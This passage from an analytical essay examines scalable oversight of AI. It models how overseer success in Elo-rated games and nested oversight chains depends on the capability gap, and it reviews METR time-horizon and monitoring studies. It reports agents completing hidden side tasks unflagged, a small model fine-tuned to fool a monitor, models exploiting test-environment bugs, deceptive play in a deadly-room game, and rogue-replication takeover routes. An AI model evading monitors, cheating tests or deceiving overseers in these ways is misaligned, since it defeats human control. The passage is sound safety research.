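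If the overseer and the overseen system have the same general Elo, g, they are evenly matched when 200 + 0.5g = g, which gives g = 400. If the overseer is 100 points behind, its skill is 200 + 0.5(g − 100), and they are evenly matched when the overseen system is at g = 300. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning at higher levels.

| General Elo of the overseen system | Overseer at the same level | Overseer 100 points behind | Overseer 400 points behind |
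|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 43% | 24% |
| 800 | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| 1200 | 9% | 7% | 3% |

Down each column, the gap stays the same while the chance of successful oversight falls sharply. In the bottom row, an overseer with no gap does as badly as one that is 400 points behind in the row above. A "safe gap" measured on weak models in this game would be badly wrong for strong ones.

In general, write a_G and a_H for the heights at which the two lines start, m_G and m_H for their slopes, g for the overseen system's general Elo and d for the gap. The overseer's lead in oversight Elo is then

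lead = (a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) · g − m_G · d

The gap alone determines who wins only if the slopes are equal, because only then does the middle term vanish. As both sides improve, a fixed gap becomes safer if the overseer's slope is steeper, as in Mafia, and more dangerous if the overseen system's slope is steeper, as in Backdoor Code. In Debate, m_H is close to zero, so the lead depends on g − d, the general Elo of the judge who acts as overseer, and not on the size of the gap.

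Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should give the overseer a head start and a steep slope, and the overseen system a shallow one. This guidance is useful because people can partly choose the game, for example by having a model's claims debated instead of accepting its advice. It works only as long as the lines stay straight, and the evidence for that covers a narrow range. The paper reports its success rates, including those for chains of overseers, at a gap of 400 points, but its weakest and strongest models are only 274 points apart.

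### Untrained adversaries and newer models

Engels and colleagues instructed their models to evade oversight but did not train them to, and a trained model might be much better at it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) comes closer to this case, with eight models that had learned during training to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the models' chains of thought and tried to tell cheating from honest work. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch, so the overseen side's slope was clearly not flat for these trained opponents, whereas it was flat in Debate and nearly flat in Wargames. Larger monitors did better, but the largest was not much better than the middle one. The monitors' gains may have been levelling off, though three sizes are too few to establish a plateau.

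Another problem with prompting is that some models are reluctant to play the villain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. A model that played half-heartedly would stay in the study and receive a low rating as the overseen system, even if it could do better. Reluctance still varies greatly among recent models. *Four Bridges* (2026) used a game in which one agent knows that a room is deadly and the others do not. The informed agent behaved deceptively, for instance by luring others into the room or staying silent, in 6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and in 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Models from the same company also differed widely. A slope fitted to such a group could reflect how companies had trained their models to behave as much as how capable the models were.

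The length of a game also affects how widely ratings spread. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models separately on different kinds of social game. The standard deviation of their ratings was 26 points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in open-ended ones. The models' order also changed with the kind of game. In simple games defined by a table of payoffs, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version last. If oversight games behave similarly, slopes measured over a few rounds may understate how much general ability matters when a system works under supervision for days. A larger effect could favour either the overseer or the system.

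Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026. Coffey and colleagues cite the experiment as a framework for their negotiation study, but they did not count missed deceptions, so the win rates needed for the ratings cannot be calculated from their results. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. Playing the same games with newer models against these older ones would widen the range of general Elo considerably. It would also test overseers against systems more than 400 points stronger, where the published success rates are still extrapolated.

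## Chains of oversight, where each checked system checks the next

Nested oversight might cross a capability gap that is too wide for one overseer by splitting it into smaller steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the chain continues up to the system that people want to control. Engels and colleagues note that AI companies have made similar plans. OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan was to build a roughly human-level automated researcher that would help oversee more capable models, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a similar process called bootstrapping.

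If chains worked well, the breakdown point of a single overseer would matter much less, because each overseer would have to cover only part of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues used their Elo curves to estimate how well chains would work, and most of their results are discouraging.

### Smaller gaps, more chances to fail

Their model begins with a trusted overseer and a target system D points above it in general Elo, the rating of broad ability. They divide D into n equal steps. The starting overseer checks a system D/n points above itself, that system checks one another D/n points higher, and the last step reaches the target. Every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step:

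P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, which makes every p larger, but it also adds another factor below 1 to the product.

The product has a simple form if one point of general Elo adds one point of oversight Elo in both roles, so that both slopes equal 1. Set the starting overseer's oversight Elo to 0 and write R for the target system's. After k steps, the current overseer has climbed kD/n points, so its rating is kD/n. The system it now has to check is still (n − k − 1) steps short of the target, so that system's rating is R − D + (k + 1)D/n. The overseen system's lead is the difference between the two:

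R − D + D/n

The k has cancelled out, which means that every step is equally hard. Putting this lead into the Elo formula and multiplying n equal chances gives

P(n) = (1 + 10^((R − D + D/n)/400))^(−n)

D − R is the overseer's head start, meaning its lead over an overseen system with the same general Elo. The table shows two cases, both with a general gap of 400 points. The head start is 400 points when R is 0 and zero when R is 400.

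| Steps | One step, R = 0 | Whole chain, R = 0 | One step, R = 400 | Whole chain, R = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% | 44.3% | 0.03% |

With the head start, two steps do slightly better than one, but three steps lose some of that gain. No step can succeed more than 90.9% of the time, however finely the chain is divided, because that is the success rate of an overseer 400 points ahead of its opponent. Past a certain point, extra steps add risk and hardly make any single step safer. Without a head start, even an infinitely small step has only a 50% chance of success, so using a chain lowers the overall chance of success.

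### The best number of steps

The equal-slopes formula has no exact solution for the best n, but Engels and colleagues prove what happens in three situations. If the overseer has no head start (R = D), one step is best. One step is also best in the limit where R becomes very large and the overseer is hopelessly outmatched. At the other extreme, where the overseer's head start is enormous, the best number of steps approaches

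n* = D · ln(10) / 400

At D = 1,500, the formula gives 8.63 steps, and their numerical search over whole numbers of steps found 9. The ideal step size, D/n*, is about 174 points of general Elo regardless of the total gap. At a gap of 400, the formula gives 2.3 steps, and the best whole number is 2.

Chains therefore help much more over wide gaps than narrow ones. With equal slopes and an acceptable failure chance of 5%, a single overseer needs a head start of about 910 points to oversee a system across a 400-point gap, while a two-step chain needs about 835. Across a 1,000-point gap, a single overseer needs about 1,510 points and a six-step chain needs about 990. A 990-point head start is still large, since an overseer with it would beat an equally capable opponent about 997 times in 1,000. A chain multiplies an advantage that the overseer must already have from another source, such as better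 tools, more computing power or a task that is easier to check than to subvert.

One counterintuitive result in the paper is that a larger gap in general Elo makes oversight easier when the gap in oversight Elo is held fixed. If R stays at 0 while D rises from 400 to 1,000, the best chain's success rises from 57.7% to about 95%. This happens because raising D without raising R increases the head start, meaning that overseen systems need a lot of general ability to become only slightly better at evading oversight. The result does not imply that a more capable version of the same system would be safer, because in a real game it would normally have a higher R as well.

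### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues then applied the model to their four games, using the slopes and starting heights they had fitted and choosing the best number of steps for each. At a general Elo gap of 400 points, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Chain succeeds | Chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
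| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

None of these results is close to acceptable for a dangerous system. The results for Mafia and Wargames are poor even though general ability helped the overseer more than the overseen system in both, because an overseer can narrow the gap and still be far behind.

The 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked at random between the two answers would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Engels and colleagues use this difference to explain why their estimate for Debate settles at around 50% as the gap widens. The explanation works for a single debate, but a judge who guessed in two successive debates would get both right only 25% of the time. In a shorter summary, Engels and colleagues write that success in the games falls to about zero beyond a gap of roughly 1,000 points, and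 they make no exception for Debate.

It is also unclear why Debate would need a chain. If stronger debaters are no harder to judge than weaker ones, the starting judge could judge the target directly, and the same is true, according to the paper's case analysis, of any game where the overseen side's skill is flat. Yet in the fitted model the best number of steps for Debate rises with the gap, presumably because the fitted line for debaters slopes slightly upwards. The best number also rises in Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and a single step is best beyond it, because the overseen systems' steeper line eventually overtakes the overseers'.

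All four percentages are extrapolations, because no two of the 14 models were more than 274 points apart. A 400-point chain would have to end at 1503 if it started from the weakest model, at 1103, and at 1777 if it started from the strongest, at 1377. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines stay straight up to those scores, with no plateau.

The starting point matters because the slopes differ, but neither the abstract nor the conclusion gives a starting point alongside the percentages. Even with the full 274-point gap, the strongest programmers in Backdoor Code did not clearly beat the weakest reviewers more than half the time. A fall to 10% at 400 points therefore seems too steep for a chain that starts from those reviewers. It would make more sense for a chain that starts higher up, where the programmers' lead is larger because their line is steeper.

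These estimates are also too uncertain for their decimal places to be meaningful. If a single step has an estimated 10.0% chance of success and the estimated difference in oversight Elo is wrong by 100 points, the true chance could be about 6% or about 16%. An error of that size is plausible when extrapolating beyond the tested models.

### The Compton constant and the half-life of control

Engels and colleagues hope to use better versions of these experiments to estimate the Compton constant, the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. They write that the win probability "serves as an estimate for p", where p is that chance. But the win probability is the overseer's chance of winning, so the estimate should be 1 minus that number. They do not offer the four percentages above as estimates of the constant, and would first want to repeat the work with more realistic games, including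 ones based on the methods companies use to train and control models.

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, went further in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He said his calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and he urged companies to calculate the constant for themselves. His figure resembles the failure rates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames at a 400-point gap, but the article does not show how he reached it. If it does come from these games, it has all their limitations. In a later interview, for CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he put the chance of losing control within the next few decades at "way above 50%" if companies race without any restraint.

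In the model, the chance of failure depends on the game, the capability gap, the number of steps and the level at which the chain starts. Two companies could both calculate it correctly and get very different answers, so "constant" is a misleading word for it.

The comparison with Compton is also less helpful than it looks. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces his number to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported a threshold of about three in one million. Engels and colleagues give a figure ten times higher, and the Guardian's version is one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later rejected the idea of a probability and wrote that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists supported him, finding that the air would always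 lose more energy through radiation than the reactions could supply. Nobody has a comparable argument that a capable AI system cannot get past its overseer. A Compton constant for AI would be based on win rates and fitted lines, which justify much less confidence.

The constant describes one run of a chain. If companies keep building stronger systems, they will need a new run for each, and the half-life of control becomes a number of rounds. With a 10% chance of failure per round, it is

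ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 rounds

If a round came once a year, control would more likely than not be lost by the seventh year. At the success rate for Debate, the half-life would be about one round. At the rates for the other three games, control would probably fail in the first round. A half-life of 100 rounds would require a failure chance of about 0.7% per round.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every round. If each round made the next one safer, control might have no half-life. For example, if the chance of failure started at 10% and halved every round, the chance of never losing control would be about 81%. If the risk grew instead, as the Backdoor Code curves would predict for a fixed gap, a half-life based on the first round would be too long.

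### Errors that overseers share

Multiplying the chances of success is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. In the two-step chain above, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the product is 57.7%. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if the two failures always happened together, but only 52% of the time if they never did.

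For given failure rates at each step, a chain is more likely to succeed when failures at different steps coincide, because fewer runs then contain a failure. But errors shared between an overseer and the system it checks lower the chance of success at that step. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an AI verifier trained on the same kind of data as the system it checks will tend to accept that system's plausible falsehoods, so a company's confidence could rise while its models' alignment declined.

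The Elo model gives each overseer a single rating, so it cannot show whether an overseer is unusually bad at catching closely related models. A company that built a chain from its own models would rely on exactly those pairings, because each model would check its successor. The experiment mixed models from several companies, so its average win rates may overstate how well such a chain would work.

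*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write, defend and test software, is more hopeful. It agrees that when models certify models in a closed loop, their checks lose the independence that makes them informative, and it argues that the organisational safeguards in existing standards cannot detect this loss. But it also holds that companies can restore much of the independence by using different kinds of checker, especially deterministic ones, which always give the same verdict on the same input. They would have to measure how independent the checkers were. For a chain of overseers, this probably means mixing model families and adding mechanical tests wherever a task allows them, but many of the most important judgements, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, have no mechanical test.

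### Whether a passed check earns trust

The hardest assumption to defend is that a system becomes trustworthy once an overseer has succeeded against it. In the four games, Engels and colleagues told every overseen model to act as an adversary. A reviewer that spots a planted fault wins the game, but the programmer that planted it is still an adversary, and nobody would want it as the next overseer. Getting a trusted system requires a further step, such as retraining or replacing the one that was caught, and the model of the chain includes no chance that this step fails.

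A company would not know whether a new system had bad aims, so it would promote the systems that passed an overseer's checks to be overseers themselves. How far it could trust them would depend on how common bad aims were among new systems. If half of new systems have bad aims, and an overseer catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the rest, then on average 10 bad systems and 47.5 good ones pass out of every 100. About 17% of the newly trusted overseers are then bad. If only one new system in ten had bad aims, the share would be about 2%. The chain is much safer in the second case even though the overseer is equally accurate, and an Elo rating can't be used to tell which case applies.

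Retesting makes this worse, because a company that made superficial changes to a failed system and tested it again would give bad systems a second chance to pass. With two independent attempts in the first example, the share of bad overseers rises to about 27%. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studied this kind of selection in simulated populations of models. Most of the alignment strategies it tried ended with deceptive models that scored highly on the tests but had little of the value the tests were meant to measure. Results improved on all measures only when the evaluators became more capable and the tests also adapted. A chain supplies more capable evaluators by design, but someone would still have to keep changing the tests. The simulations used simple rules, so they show how a chain could go wrong but not how often it would.

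Models can also become less safe between checks. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained initially aligned models on their own safe outputs, and the models became less safe from round to round. The work covers only two model families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and no overseer checked the models between rounds. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a trustworthy model's direct descendants will be trustworthy by default. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that failures can persist across successors if attempts to correct them are ineffective. An early failure of this kind is especially damaging in a chain because every later check depends on the model that failed. The product formula accounts for this by treating any single failure as a failure of the whole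 chain.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more careful version of the process, with people involved at every stage. Many copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming (roughly, hiding bad aims behind good behaviour), rather than simply passing it. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the team that assesses the next agent. The chain therefore depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the assessors overestimated the first successor's trustworthiness, a member of the next assessment team might have reasons to mislead the others.

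Outside criticism of the nested model seems sparse. When Engels and colleagues posted their summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether debate would be limited by the judge's own alignment and its resistance to deception. The judge's oversight Elo roughly measures its resistance to deception, but the model does not account for its alignment. It assumes that every overseer in the chain is trying to win.

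### Finding the intermediate systems

A chain also needs a suitable system at each step. The models in the study met this requirement, since no two neighbours in the ranking were more than 46 points apart, far less than the ideal step of about 174 points. Google's models alone had no gap wider than 61 points, and Meta's had none wider than 49, so either company could have built a chain across its own part of the range.

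Uneven steps lower the chance of success slightly. In the worked case with a 400-point head start, two steps of 200 points succeed 57.7% of the time, while steps of 100 and 300 points succeed 54.3% of the time, which is still better than a single step. Equal steps are not always best, however. If the overseer's slope is steeper, its lead is smallest at the bottom of the chain, so the early steps should be shorter than the later ones.

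The bigger risk is a jump at the top, where no intermediate system exists yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* presents it as a hope that the gap at each stage will stay small enough for the current agent to do the extra research needed to align its successor. A developer could keep the gap small by training and checking intermediate models before attempting a much stronger one, but this would take time and computing power, and a competitor might skip it. The developer also couldn't be sure how large a step it was taking, because General Elo can only be measured once a model exists. If a model were unexpectedly capable, a planned step of 170 points could become one of 400 before anyone had checked it.

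## Task time horizons and other measures of the capability gap

Arena ratings reflect which replies people prefer, and a 400-point gap means little to anyone who doesn't follow the leaderboard. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The capability gap is then the ratio of two models' horizons, and METR has tested whether that ratio predicts how often one model can do unwanted work without the other detecting it.

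### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has each model attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most task lengths come from paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic regression which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

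P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 in 2. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8, and a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An overseer with the same pattern would keep missing some problems however many times it repeated its checks.

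METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Some oversight can be split up in the same way, as when many copies of a weak monitor each read part of a long record and look for one forbidden action. Deciding whether a month of research contains a subtle, deliberate flaw is much harder to divide, so a monitor's short time horizon is probably a bigger handicap for that task.

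### The horizon ratio

The horizon ratio is the overseen system's time horizon divided by the overseer's:

r = h_system / h_overseer

If the system has a horizon of 8 hours and the overseer has one of 2 hours, the ratio r is 4. A ratio is a difference on a logarithmic scale, so the condition for gaps in general Elo applies here too. The ratio alone can predict the outcome only if doubling a model's horizon helps it equally as the overseer and as the system being overseen.

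Some of the measurement error cancels out in the ratio. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a factor of nearly five. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR says the errors for different models are highly correlated. If the tasks are too easy, both horizons come out too long, and their ratio changes less. The errors cancel this way only if both horizons come from the same set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that mixing old and new figures could still distort the ratio.

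### What the monitoring study found

In its January 2026 monitoring study, METR gave an agent a main task and a side task, and told it to complete the side task without arousing suspicion. The monitor knew only about the main task. The six main tasks would take a person between about 2 minutes and 8 hours, according to METR's table (the text gives a maximum of 4 hours). The nine side tasks would take between about 10 seconds and 2 hours.

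The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor, set to a 5% false positive rate, did not flag it. Agents with longer time horizons completed the task unflagged more often, and monitors with longer horizons caught more. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the unflagged share rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's. METR concluded that this ratio "seems predictive", and the hedge is appropriate because the evidence is a correlation across a few models and tasks. METR did not publish a ratio at which oversight breaks down.

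An agent can raise its unflagged share by being harder to catch or by being better at side tasks, because failed side tasks lower the share. Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game also mixed these two abilities. To help separate them, METR also published results for only the runs in which the side task succeeded. GPT-5 failed its side task in just 9% of runs, so the two measures should be close for the strongest agents. Refusals also distort the share; o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, almost always refused three of the side tasks.

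The results were less clear when monitors could read the agents' reasoning, because METR had less data and some records were too long for the older monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of its runs, and METR counted each of these as a suspicion score of zero. Most of these failures involved agents with visible reasoning, whose records were longest. Part of the apparent weakness of low-horizon monitors therefore came from a limit on how much text they could process, which METR could fix by splitting up the records.

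The study's opening summary still gives the increase in the catch rate from seeing GPT-5's reasoning as over 50 percentage points, which matches the figures from before METR corrected them to 52% and 80%. According to the footnotes, METR averaged the rates over all the monitors, weak and strong, so 52% is not the catch rate a company should expect from a good monitor.

METR expected a task's length to affect how hard it is to monitor, but found no convincing effect. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because three of the six main tasks were versions of the same exercise and only one took longer than 75 minutes. METR had also timed people on just two of the 15 main and side tasks, and the other lengths were estimates. METR thinks agents with better strategies might have been more sensitive to task length.

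General capability can also be a poor guide to how two particular models will fare against each other. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates to have about 200 billion. The smaller model had been fine-tuned directly against that monitor. A safe horizon ratio measured on agents without such training could be far too generous for an agent that has had it.

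METR eventually wants to find scaling laws for monitors and learn how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. For this reason, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the results by the relative strength of the monitor and the model. Reliable scaling laws would be very useful to companies, which need to check a huge number of runs and would prefer not to pay for their best model to read them all.

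### How a lag turns into a ratio

If time horizons double every D months, an overseer that is L months behind the system it watches faces a horizon ratio of

r = 2^(L/D)

If time horizons double every 4 months, an overseer 8 months behind is two doublings behind, so the ratio of the two models' time horizons is 4. The ratio stays at 4 as long as the overseer is replaced by a newer model on the same schedule and the doubling time does not change.

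If the overseer is instead a human of fixed ability, the ratio of the system's time horizon to the overseer's grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, because the system's horizon doubles three times a year. This growth rate does not depend on the starting ratio, which is hard to define because the scale uses human time as its unit and a person with enough time could finish very long tasks. METR's study used only AI monitors, so it does not provide a starting value either.

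The table shows how both results change with the doubling time. METR's original work on time horizons discussed doubling times of about 7 and 4 months, and the 3.6-month figure comes from press reports of its latest update.

| Doubling time | Ratio for an overseer 8 months behind | Yearly growth in the ratio for a fixed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 8-fold |
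| 3.6 months | 4.7 | 10-fold |

A company that always used an eight-month-old model as its monitor would therefore see the ratio rise if progress sped up. To keep the ratio at 4 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the company would have to shorten the lag to 7.2 months.

If oversight breaks down at a ratio r*, the same formula gives D · log₂ r* as the longest lag a company can allow. At a doubling time of 4 months, a breakdown ratio of 2 allows a lag of 4 months, and a ratio of 16 allows 16 months. A new oversight method that worked at ten times the old ratio would keep a fixed overseer effective for about 13 more months. That is little time for such a large improvement, so better methods alone probably won't be enough for a fixed overseer.

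Not every relevant ability is growing this fast. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without writing any chain of thought. Models such as GPT-5.5 had 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. When an overseer can read a system's reasoning, the main concern is what the system can do without writing anything down. On these figures, that is still very little compared with what it can do in total, and the difference is growing. This is reassuring only as long as the reasoning that models write remains readable and honest.

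### From a time horizon to a bound on risk

A company can ask whether a system is capable enough to be dangerous before asking whether an overseer could cope with it. METR took this approach in its 2025 assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which consider two routes to a loss of control. In one, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise causes a rapid jump in capabilities. In the other, called rogue replication, AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently and resist being shut down. If a model can't do either, METR thinks the overall risk of an AI takeover is probably low.

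In its assessment of GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental" development, meaning a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to pose these risks. METR later acknowledged that this reasoning could be circular, because the definition limits the capability gain that the assessment is supposed to bound. Its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered a fixed six-month period instead.

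That argument starts from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR resampled its data many times to estimate a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It dated each starting point 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other reasonable methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours.

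A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as building fault-tolerant infrastructure for running a language model. Its 80% horizon might be about a quarter as long, or 5 hours. METR found that agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on its tests. It judged that speeding up research tenfold would require close to full automation, and that surviving independently while the authorities looked for it would take much more reliability than such a model had. It concluded that the risk from these models over the six months was very low.

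The last step is the weakest, because no experiment connects a number of hours to either danger. The argument needs only a level safely below the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but choosing that level still takes judgement. The projection also assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It left little room for faster growth. If the time horizon doubled every 4 months, it would grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 9 hours in seven months, and the supposed worst case was only about one and a half times that. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't independently verified, including one that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

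A threshold of this kind is useful while models are well below it, because the company can argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. A model that passed it would not necessarily be dangerous, but the company would then need evidence that the model was trustworthy or that its overseers could contain it. A horizon ratio could provide some of the evidence about containment.

### The measurement ceiling of 2026

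Models' time horizons soon exceeded what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent so far on each task. Even this agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. By early 2026 METR described its larger set of tasks as "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's horizon at at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

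A lower bound on the system's time horizon gives only a lower bound on the ratio of its horizon to the overseer's. If the system's horizon was at least 16 hours and the overseer's was 4 hours, the ratio was at least 4 and could have been much higher. If both horizons were above 16 hours, METR's tests could not measure the difference between them.

Cheating caused a second problem. When METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. The last column compares each estimate with the 4-hour horizon of a hypothetical overseer.

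| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.8 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 18 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | over 68 |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The first would put the model below the 20-hour bound used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the other two would put it far above. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it no longer relied on the model's measured time horizon. It relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

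Counting cheating as failure could be misleading for control, although it makes sense for measuring how much honest software work a model can do. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment shows some of the skill it would need to get around an overseer, but earns no credit for it under the usual scoring rule.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends its measurements to much harder work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. These figures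 are second-hand, and the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates, so results at the new top of the scale are probably less certain than those in the old middle.

### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, but real work is often messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

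Fitting the logistic curve to these pairs of numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. But they agree with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

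The large gap between a working week and about two hours might not affect the horizon ratio much, because the ratio stays the same if messy work reduces the overseer's horizon and the system's by the same factor. It would change if one role depended more on the abilities that benchmarks miss, and overseeing may well be that role. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Its staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI overseer would have to design tests and judge arguments. In the monitoring study, too, monitors often noticed behaviour unrelated to the task but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. So a monitor with a long horizon on checkable tasks could be a worse overseer than the ratio implies.

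If a single miss by the overseer is enough for disaster, the fairest comparison may be between the system's 50% horizon and the overseer's 95% or 99% horizon, which is much shorter. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to be similar to the 50% and 80% trends, but the OpenAI figures suggest this may not hold in real work.

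### Capability indexes

A time horizon is measured on one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so a single saturated test matters less. The capability gap on this index is a difference in points, and multiplying a time lag by the rate of progress in points converts it into a gap.

That rate may have risen recently. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how AI had affected the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If scores grow twice as fast, an overseer 8 months behind trails by as many points as one 16 months behind did at the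 old rate.

The figure depends heavily on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times with models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other versions of the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

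An index also doesn't directly measure how well oversight works. Nobody has published a curve relating a difference in index points to a catch rate, as METR has begun to do for time horizons. Until someone does, an index can help show that a gap is growing, but not whether it has become too wide.

### Acceleration of AI research

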